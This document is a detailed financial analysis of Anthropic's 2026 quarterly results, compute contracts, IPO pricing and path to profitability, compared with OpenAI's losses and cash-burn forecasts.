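Paying the premium can still be profitable. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures told Shao that Anthropic's results implied a gross margin of 85%. At that margin, serving customers costs about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Even if the price of that compute doubled, Anthropic would earn more by serving a customer than by turning the customer away.

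The same margin suggests that the expensive short-term compute mostly made room for research. At 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers cost at most $2.5 billion in the quarter, while Anthropic spent nearly twice that, about $4.9 billion, on compute from longer contracts. Some of that compute may not have been usable for paying customers, because not all chips suit all work, demand has peaks, and free users need capacity too. But Anthropic could probably have served its paying customers without most of the short-term compute if it had been willing to train and experiment less, which would make the third-quarter loss partly a choice.

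Campbell Hutcheson, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, thought the choice could be rational. Hutcheson told Shao that a lab's revenue often depends on being first with a capability, as with ChatGPT and Claude Code, so paying extra to get there sooner can make sense. The best models also command higher prices and help a lab make its other models cheaper to train and run. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, was more worried. The pressure on margins had arrived sooner than Trzcinka expected, and revenue would have to grow fast enough to cover the company's future commitments.

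Part of the increase in compute spending was predictable. SpaceX had charged Anthropic a reduced fee in May and June, and the terms it disclosed in May set the full fee at $3.75 billion a quarter from July. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would have risen by at least $1.25 billion from the second quarter to the third. Adjusted profit still rose in the third quarter, the first without the discount, although Zitron had argued that the discount produced the second-quarter profit.

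Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a lab that became profitable because it was short of compute would then increase its spending until it was losing money again. Anthropic did buy much more compute in the third quarter, but it would still have made an operating profit if not for the donation charge. The quarter doesn't settle whether Patel is right, because Anthropic was still short of capacity.

### Will 2026 be a profitable year?

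The 2028 guidance was about a full year, so the right comparison is with 2026 as a whole.

| $ million | Revenue | GAAP operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4,731 | −1,667 | −575 |
| April to June | 11,555 | 974 | 2,195 |
| July to September | 16,956 | −567 | 2,543 |
| **Nine months** | **33,242** | **−1,260** | **4,163** |
| Needed from October to December for a profitable year | | More than 1,260 | Better than −4,163 |

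Under GAAP, Anthropic will be profitable for 2026 only if it makes an operating profit of more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter, which would be slightly more than in its best quarter so far. On the adjusted measure, the year is almost certain to be profitable, because only a fourth-quarter loss of more than $4.2 billion would prevent it.

If Anthropic's fourth-quarter results match the third quarter's except for the donation charge, the company will finish 2026 with a GAAP operating profit of about $170 million. If the charge also recurs, the company will have an operating loss of about $1.8 billion for the year.

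Anthropic does not appear to have published a profit forecast for the fourth quarter. The company warns in its prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, and the 2 November version left run-rate revenue at the end of October blank, Rijo notes. Slowing growth was the main question for some investors at Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Williams raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was close to saturation, in which case revenue growth might slow further from the fourth quarter on.

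Growth appears to have slowed considerably by September. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, only slightly above the $65 billion run-rate Anthropic reached in July. If the run-rate is a fair guide to July's sales, monthly revenue grew by only about 3% to 5% in August and September, though holidays may have reduced growth. At that pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be around $19 billion. If there were no donation charge and share-based pay stayed at about $1.1 billion, Anthropic would then need an adjusted margin of about 12.5% in the fourth quarter to make a GAAP profit for the year. Its adjusted margin was 15% in the third quarter, so it could spend somewhat more on compute, but not much more.

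Anthropic's listing could change this calculation. At many technology companies, some share awards vest only after the company goes public, and the company then books several years of that pay in a single quarter. If Anthropic's awards work this way, the charge could easily exceed the profit it needs. Dina reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, which could also increase donations. Whether 2026 counts as a profitable year under GAAP may therefore depend more on how Anthropic pays its staff and matches their gifts than on its revenue or chip costs.

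Investors may not care much whether Anthropic makes a profit or a loss for the full year. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when the results came out. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion a year in profit after tax.

Anthropic may already have had its first profitable full year, if the year runs from October to September and pay in shares and donations don't count. Its revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35.3 billion. It made an operating loss in the last quarter of 2025, when compute alone cost at least $900 million more than its revenue, so its GAAP loss for the twelve months was more than $2 billion. On the adjusted measure it probably made a profit, because costs in that quarter would have had to be about three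 times revenue to wipe out the $4.2 billion it earned in 2026.

InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* says Anthropic has not announced when it will publish its full-year results. The article's estimate of 20 February 2027 is a guess, made by adding 90 days to the article's date.

### Cash over nine months

The guidance may have referred to cash instead of profit, and Anthropic is further ahead of its plan on cash than on profit. It had planned to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026, but its operations generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Shao, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter.

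In the first half, cash from operations was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted profit, partly because of when Anthropic received and made payments. In the third quarter the two were nearly equal, so the earlier boost neither recurred nor reversed.

Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half. To have burned cash over the nine months, it would have had to spend more than $6.1 billion on them in the third quarter. That is possible, since the company has begun buying chips and plans to build data centres, but it would be an abrupt change.

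### The forecasts against the outcomes

Anthropic's revenue forecasts were all too low, and those from 2025 were far too low. Its spending forecast was much more accurate. In December 2025 it expected to spend about $19 billion on compute in 2026, and it spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months. Its revenue in those nine months was nearly twice what it had hoped for in the whole year.

Outside forecasts could also be too high. In July, Brookhart and colleagues forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. According to 许's Chinese summary of their work, *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, this meant GAAP operating profit at a margin of about 6%. Those two numbers imply revenue of roughly $16.7 billion, within 2% of the actual figure. The profit forecast was about $1.6 billion too high, but that gap was smaller than the donation charge, which an outside analyst could hardly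 have predicted. Without that charge, Anthropic would have beaten the forecast.

| Forecast | Reported by | What it predicted | Outcome by 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Information | Positive cash flow in 2027, on revenue of $12 billion (base case) or up to $34.5 billion (best case) | Revenue of $33.2 billion and operating cash flow of $6.6 billion in nine months of 2026 |
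| Summer 2025, base case (the 2028 guidance) | The Wall Street Journal | Cash burn of about a third of revenue in 2026; break-even over a full year in 2028 | For nine months of 2026, a GAAP operating loss of 4% of revenue and an adjusted operating profit of 13% |
| Summer 2025, best case | Futurum Group | Revenue of $70 billion and cash flow of $17 billion in 2028 | Third-quarter revenue equivalent to $67.8 billion a year |
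| December 2025, best case | The Information | Revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026; positive cash flow in 2028 | Revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months; positive operating cash flow |
| February 2026, Amodei | Dwarkesh Patel | A profit possible in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough | Undecided under GAAP; almost certain on the adjusted measure |
| May 2026, second quarter | The Next Web | Revenue of $10.9 billion; operating profit of $559 million (adjusted) | Revenue of $11.6 billion; adjusted operating profit of about $2.2 billion; GAAP operating profit of $974 million |
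| May 2026, rest of the year | Futurum Group | Spending on data centres could bring back losses | Third-quarter GAAP operating loss of $567 million; adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion |
| July 2026, third quarter | Brookhart and colleagues | GAAP operating profit of more than $1 billion | GAAP operating loss of $567 million |
| August 2026, third quarter | Financial Times | A profit on the adjusted measure | Adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion |

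## Whether the compute contracts leave room for profit

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice and at a high price. It has also signed long contracts for cheaper capacity. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion as of 2 November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. An amendment eight days later put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

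These contracts fix much of Anthropic's spending years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy only $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The October version of the S-1 described the largest contracts. The table follows a summary in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026), except that Google's figure comes from the November amendment and SpaceX's notice period from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

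| Supplier | $ billion | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Owed even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Same |
| Broadcom | 161.2, before interest | Five-year leases | Equipment built around Google's AI chips |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | To 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
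| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | To 2033 | Charges begin as Anthropic accepts the capacity |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | To 2034 | Same |
| AMD | More than 20 | First capacity in 2027 | If Anthropic buys everything it has committed to |
| More of Google's AI chips | 125 to 150 | Purchases from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions |

Several smaller totals circulated in October. Tully added up seven contracts and got $630 billion, 70% of which ($441 billion) was "non-cancellable". The seven were probably the first seven in the table, which came to $637 billion before Google's figure rose. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for $431 billion of the $637 billion, so their contracts must make up most of Tully's $441 billion.

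Adding AMD and the later chip purchases brings the total to about $800 billion. Mowshowitz gave that figure in October, as did Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the $265 billion gap between Tully's article and the amendment a week later therefore comes from contracts that Anthropic already had and Tully left out. The rest presumably comes from smaller contracts and from deals signed in October. Forlini published a different partial sum of $542 billion to $567 billion. In September Reuters saw a confidential draft with at least $518 billion for six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

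Under its non-cancellable contracts, Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies for capacity whether or not it uses it, but only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic starts paying for it a year late.

About a quarter of the $895.4 billion in commitments is less certain than the other $681.6 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. Some of the suppliers in these deals still need financing, buildings or official approvals, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

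Anthropic expects to pay $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, MarketWatch reports. The other half of the total is due by 2045. Spread evenly from 2031 to 2045, it would be about $30 billion a year, much less than the average before 2031. Some of these later payments are probably for electricity. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

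The first year's figure may understate what Anthropic will pay SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that year's payments to firm long-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones, which leaves about $20 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX expects to deliver all its capacity by December 2026 and will then charge about $3.1 billion a month, bringing the year's total to roughly $35 billion. The schedule therefore seems to include SpaceX payments only until April and May 2027, the earliest Anthropic could leave. If Anthropic stays, it will pay about $15 billion more than the schedule shows. Cape Fear Advisors worries instead that SpaceX could end the deal before the replacement capacity is ready.

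### From renting compute to equipping data centres

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly rented computing from suppliers that bought and housed the chips. It is now also pursuing a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, buildings and power and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases or buys the equipment inside. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

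Anthropic expects long-term savings from this. It also wants more control because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Claude. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 that these companies could put their own computing needs first or learn about its plans from its orders.

The change will also make operating profit and free cash flow harder to compare with earlier quarters. Suppose Anthropic wants $10 billion of chips that will last five years, and that suppliers charge 9% interest. The table shows the first year under four arrangements, excluding the cost of power and buildings.

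| Invented example, first year, $ billion | Effect on operating profit | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Rents the chips as a service | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Buys them with its own cash | −2.0 | −10.0 |
| Leases them on terms that amount to a purchase | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Same lease, with a supplier's loan covering the payments | −2.0 | 0 |

If Anthropic buys the chips, it pays $10 billion at once but records only $2.0 billion of depreciation a year. GAAP treats some leases as purchases on credit. Under such a lease, Anthropic would record the same depreciation, and its first $2.6 billion payment would consist of $0.9 billion of interest and $1.7 billion of debt repayment. Operating profit excludes the interest, and free cash flow excludes the debt repayment because accountants class it as financing.

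Operating profit is therefore $0.6 billion higher under the last three arrangements than under the first, although the chips are identical. If Anthropic moves from renting chips to owning them, its compute cost ratio may improve even if its compute gets no cheaper. Free cash flow could look terrible or excellent in the same year, depending on who lends the money.

The last row resembles a real arrangement. Broadcom can take up to $42 billion of chip rent as notes from Anthropic, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe $64.6 billion. The $22.6 billion of interest would add to its net loss but not reduce its operating profit.

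Google could provide another $20 billion of financing and Amazon another $15 billion, according to Forlini. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic may therefore have less access to supplier financing if its revenue falls short, which is when it would need the money most.

Little of this had reached the accounts by the middle of 2026. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic had used capital efficiently so far, but that taking direct control of its computing would test that efficiency in the coming quarters.

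Owning equipment also leaves Anthropic with the risk that chips lose value faster than expected. Data centre owners take on that risk for short-term tenants and charge them heavily for it. Anthropic will have saved money if a chip is still useful after five years, but it will have to write off the chip's remaining value if customers want something better after three.

### How much revenue the contracts require

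Payments of $447.5 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. As an illustration, if compute costs 50 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $210 billion a year to cover these payments. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

Each row of the table uses a different ratio, and the last column gives the steady growth rate, starting from the third quarter of 2026, needed to produce enough revenue over the whole period. If compute cost 73 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would just break even on adjusted operating profit, because its other costs in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and donations, were about 27 cents per dollar.

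| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Average yearly revenue needed | Multiple of the third-quarter rate | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $263 billion | 3.9 | 68% |
| 50 cents | $211 billion | 3.1 | 55% |
| 58 cents, as in the third quarter | $182 billion | 2.7 | 47% |
| 73 cents, adjusted break-even | $144 billion | 2.1 | 36% |

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, so growth of 36% a year would be a sharp slowdown. That would still be very fast for a company of its size, and it would have to continue for more than four years.

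The result depends heavily on how fast revenue grows. At 25% a year, the contracts would take 91 cents of each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic would make an adjusted operating loss of about 17 cents per dollar. At 50%, they would take 55 cents. If revenue doubled every year, they would take 23 cents, but Anthropic would then be buying much more compute than it has ordered so far.

The calculation counts each payment as a cost in the period when Anthropic makes it, although Anthropic would spread the price of any equipment it buys over several years. It also leaves out contracts signed later, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has committed to.

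It also assumes that all the conditional contracts go ahead. If all $213.8 billion of them were due before 2031 and none went ahead, the remaining payments would average $55 billion a year. At 50 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, revenue of $110 billion a year would be enough. But Anthropic would also lose the computing capacity and some of the sales that depended on it.

The contracts put pressure on profit sooner than a four-year average suggests. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is 76% more than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. Revenue would have to grow by about 31% in each of the next four quarters to keep the contracts at 50 cents per dollar of revenue, or by about 14% a quarter for Anthropic to break even on its adjusted measure.

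If revenue keeps growing by about 4% a month, as it seems to have done in August and September, Anthropic will take in about $92 billion over the four quarters. The contracts will then cost about 76 cents per dollar of revenue, slightly more than the break-even level. Mowshowitz thought growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter. If it doesn't, Anthropic could have an adjusted operating loss in the first full year of large payments.

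### Cheaper compute or unused compute

According to Williams, Anthropic will easily be able to pay for its contracts if revenue keeps growing exponentially over the coming year, but could struggle if demand is close to saturation. Williams estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

In the first case, the contracts should raise margins by replacing more expensive short-term compute. If short-term compute carried a 13% premium in the third quarter, long contracts would have added about 3 percentage points to the operating margin, or about 10 points if the premium was 50%. The contracts save money only if the new capacity replaces short-term compute, and a company that is still short of compute may use both.

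New capacity can also let Anthropic make sales it would otherwise turn away. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic has been pressing its partners to open data centres sooner because each server it uses to run its products could be extremely profitable. The accounts support this for servers used by paying customers. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, Downing reports, which is at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

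Anthropic used most of the servers for research. Before it signs a contract, it can decide to do less research and keep more profit. After signing, it can move chips from research to customers, but that helps only if customers are waiting. If demand is weak, it has to pay for the chips anyway and may as well use them for research. Long contracts turn spending on research compute, which was partly a choice in the third quarter, into a fixed cost.

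Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in its customers and revenue, and that some agreements may require it to pay for capacity it does not use, according to EconoTimes. The company writes of its revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Companies put such warnings in every prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what managers expect.

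In December 2025, Amodei told the DealBook Summit, a business conference, that Anthropic plans its compute orders around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that he thought demand had about a 90% chance of being higher. If Anthropic followed the same rule for the contracts it signed in 2026, it sees roughly a one-in-ten chance that growth will be too slow to pay for them. But Amodei was describing how to avoid defaulting, and a company with large savings can meet its obligations while making heavy losses.

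Anthropic now has enough savings to meet its compute bills through 2030 even without revenue growth. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it received about $118 billion before fees from selling shares in November. If its revenue stopped growing, its other cash costs stayed at their third-quarter level and it paid every bill on schedule, then from October 2026 to the end of 2030 it would take in $288 billion, pay $447.5 billion for compute and spend $77 billion on everything else. The shortfall of about $236 billion would use up nearly all of its $240 billion in savings. In the medium term, the contracts therefore threaten Anthropic's profits much more than its survival, although in this scenario it would enter 2031 with almost no savings and about $448 billion still to pay.

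Harrison Rolfes covers Anthropic for PitchBook. His June research note, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, set out what the prospectus would have to show to justify the company's $965 billion valuation. By the autumn he valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion, but at $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up.

MarketWatch found it reassuring that the scheduled $447.5 billion is well below the $600 billion threshold. But that threshold covers all of Anthropic's spending on AI resources, including contracts it has yet to sign. Another $36 billion a year would reach it, and Anthropic was already spending about $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter. Rolfes's 11% reduction also looks small for a case in which most costs are fixed and the revenue has not arrived.

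### What investors paid in November

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, investors could already read about both the third-quarter loss and the $900.9 billion of commitments. They paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78. The company set that price on 18 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Reports of the sum raised differ because the offering grew and because some include a separate sale to suppliers. The first plan was to sell 825 million shares, worth $64.35 billion at the top of the price range. Anthropic (2026) then announced a sale of 980 million shares, worth about $81.3 billion at the final price. The banks managing the sale used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion. Anthropic sold a further $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the final total to $119.5 billion, according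 to Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or sell computing capacity, and four appear in the table of contracts above. They gain from Anthropic's spending even if its shares do badly, so their $26.0 billion is weaker evidence about the company's prospects than money from ordinary investors. The $26.0 billion would cover more than a third of the payments due by September 2027.

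Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By around 22 November the price had fallen to $88.91, 7% above the sale price, according to InTickers, a minor stock-analysis site. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) noted that the sale's $1.5 trillion valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

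Even a $1.5 trillion valuation assumes Anthropic can do far more than pay for its compute. Anthropic would make an operating profit of about $35 billion on annual revenue of $210 billion if compute took 50 cents of each dollar of revenue and its other costs, including stock-based pay, stayed at their third-quarter share of revenue. Ritter's test for a valuation above $1.4 trillion was a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit. To pass that test at the same operating margin, with profit taxed at the US corporate rate of 21%, Anthropic would need about $750 billion of annual revenue, roughly eleven times its third-quarter rate.

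## How long rivals expect to lose money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, does not expect to make a profit until 2030. That date has barely changed since early 2025, but the amount of cash OpenAI expects to burn before then has risen by hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026 it was on course to burn more than five times as much as in 2025, which does not fit CMC Markets' suggestion in May that generative AI as a whole was leaving its cash-burn phase.

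### Five forecasts for the same five years

Smith reported that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI gave investors documents that forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, and meaningful profits by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) gives a forecast cash burn of $47 billion in 2028 and $115 billion in total through 2029. Both reports seem to describe the same plan, because both give revenue of about $100 billion in 2028 and a cash burn of 57% of revenue in 2026. The operating loss for 2028 is $27 billion larger than the cash burn, probably in part because the loss includes pay in shares.

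OpenAI has changed the plan several times since. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives yearly figures from three forecasts. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) gives five-year totals from two later ones. The table adds up the yearly figures so that all five forecasts cover the same period.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Total cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | First year of positive cash flow |
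|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14 billion | 2029 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69 billion | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | −$179 billion | 2030 |
| May 2026 | About −$305 billion | No figure |
| July 2026 | −$278 billion | No figure |

OpenAI also raised its revenue forecasts at the same time, from about $200 billion for 2030 in the second forecast to $350 billion in the last. It raised its cost forecasts by more than its revenue forecasts, as Anthropic did in December 2025.

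OpenAI's forecasts for 2030 hardly changed. It expected to generate $41 billion in cash that year in the first forecast, $38 billion in the second and $39 billion in the third. Over the same three forecasts, its expected cash burn for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion to $85 billion. In the third, cash flow improves by $90 billion between 2029 and 2030. The 2030 figure looks more like a target than a prediction, because it stayed about the same while the forecasts for earlier years kept getting worse.

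The July total of $278 billion comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan objected to the alarm over this figure because it was $27 billion better than the May projection. It was still about $100 billion worse than the projection from early 2026, if OpenAI measured cash the same way both times.

Planned spending on compute rose over the same months. In February OpenAI told investors it was aiming for around $600 billion by 2030, and the figure in the July presentation was $856 billion. The later figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change of definition. Burn can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. If a partner borrows money to build a data centre and OpenAI rents it for ten years from the start of 2028, the five-year burn includes only the three years of rent due by the end of 2030.

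OpenAI's July plan requires revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. If revenue grew at that rate every year, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion from 2026 through 2030, less than it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure alone.

OpenAI most recently said it expects to become profitable in 2030. It had given that date by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the Wall Street Journal reported it again in April. In November 2025, however, analysts at the bank HSBC projected that OpenAI would still be unprofitable in 2030, even if 44% of the world's adults used its products, and that it would need at least another $207 billion of compute, according to Fortune (2025).

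Anthropic's forecasts are a reason not to rely much on any such date. Sherwood News' *OpenAI on track to burn $85 billion in 2028*, which summarises the Journal's April report, puts Anthropic's target for profitability at 2029, a year later than its 2028 guidance. Anthropic also expected 2026 to be its worst year for losses, but its first quarter with an operating profit began in April, the same month as the Journal's report.

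### What OpenAI has lost so far

The best evidence on OpenAI's finances is its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Zitron (2026) obtained them and reported on them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
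| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| General and administrative | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.78** | **−20.92** |

The eightfold increase in Zitron's headline refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Most of that came from a $41.55 billion charge for revaluing convertible interests and warrants, the same kind of paper loss that produced Anthropic's large net loss in 2026. The charge can exceed the loss because OpenAI assigned part of its total net loss to other owners. OpenAI's operating loss grew 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold, so its operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

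In 2025, OpenAI had a net loss of $38.5 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion and, according to The Decoder, a cash burn of about $8 billion. Stock compensation presumably explains some of the difference between the operating loss and the cash burn. Unpaid bills may explain more of it, because OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Smith had put OpenAI's net loss for 2025 at $9 billion, which was almost $30 billion too low.

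OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. Three weeks later, the Financial Times put the quarter's operating loss at about $13.5 billion. The two figures are consistent because only the larger one includes pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. Neither figure comes from published accounts, and the larger one could still differ from a GAAP operating loss if OpenAI leaves out other costs.

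OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from minus 150% in the second quarter to minus 109% in the third, but growth alone may not make the company profitable. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. If that ratio continued, the margin would keep improving towards minus 24% but never reach zero.

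In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI now expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. The earlier forecast appears to be the one from early 2026, which had $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. If so, the total for the two years has hardly changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but OpenAI is burning more of it in 2026 and hopes to burn less in 2027.

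That hope depends on OpenAI's revenue tripling from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, a forecast Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Revenue plus burn roughly equals OpenAI's spending, which would be $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If OpenAI spent that much in 2027 but its revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, it would burn $75 billion.

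OpenAI's 2026 revenue forecast looks safe. The company took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and at its end-of-September run-rate of roughly $50 billion, it would take in another $12.5 billion by the end of the year without any growth. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet. If the run-rate is $50 billion in December 2026, it would have to grow by about 11% every month, to about $175 billion by the end of 2027.

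OpenAI's sales growth may have stalled by the time it made that forecast, according to reports cited in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion run-rate was also $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month earlier.

If July's five-year total still stands, OpenAI expects to burn $193 billion between 2028 and 2030. If it is to generate any cash in 2030, its burn in 2028 and 2029 would have to average more than $96 billion a year, well above the $85 billion it had once expected to be the peak.

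### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same measures

The third quarter of 2026 is the latest period for which both labs' results are available. Some of Anthropic's figures are approximate because they come from a rounded margin.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Costs, adjusted basis | −20.9 | −14.4 |
| **Adjusted operating profit or loss** | **−10.9** | **2.5** |
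| Pay in shares | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| Non-cash donations | No figure | −2.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−13.5** | **−0.6** |

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, including the share those companies receive. That share was at most about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting a fifth from its third-quarter revenue would leave $13.6 billion, still over a third more than OpenAI's.

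Anthropic's adjusted operating result was about $13.4 billion better than OpenAI's. Its higher revenue accounts for $7.0 billion of the difference and its lower costs for $6.5 billion. If the same fifth is removed from both Anthropic's revenue and its costs, lower costs account for nearly three-quarters of the difference. OpenAI's spending is therefore at least as much of a problem as its sales. With Anthropic's reported revenue and its own costs, OpenAI would still have made an adjusted loss of almost $4 billion.

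The gap is even wider including share-based pay. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses to date combined.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, or about $1.29 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's figure covers only the first nine months of the year, when its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash before spending on equipment and buildings.

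None of this was visible a year earlier. In 2025 both labs burned between 60% and 70% of their revenue, based on OpenAI's reported burn and Anthropic's forecast. In Smith's account of the 2025 documents, the labs would diverge gradually, with OpenAI burning about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before turning a profit. They diverged much faster. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year before, while Anthropic's was about twelve times its own.

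The labs also reacted differently when revenue exceeded their forecasts. Early in 2026 OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion for the year, and it now expects $35 billion. Its planned spending, again taken as revenue plus burn, rose from $55 billion to $80 billion, or five dollars for every dollar of unexpected revenue. Anthropic's revenue beat its forecasts by far more, and the company could not have bought compute fast enough to spend all the extra money, even if it had wanted to.

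### Why OpenAI spends ahead of its revenue

The usual explanation for OpenAI's losses is that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, most of whom presumably didn't pay. Its bill for running models quadrupled in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell to 33%, short of a target of 46%, partly because demand exceeded expectations and it had to buy expensive compute at short notice. Anthropic made the same kind of purchase in the third quarter of 2026.

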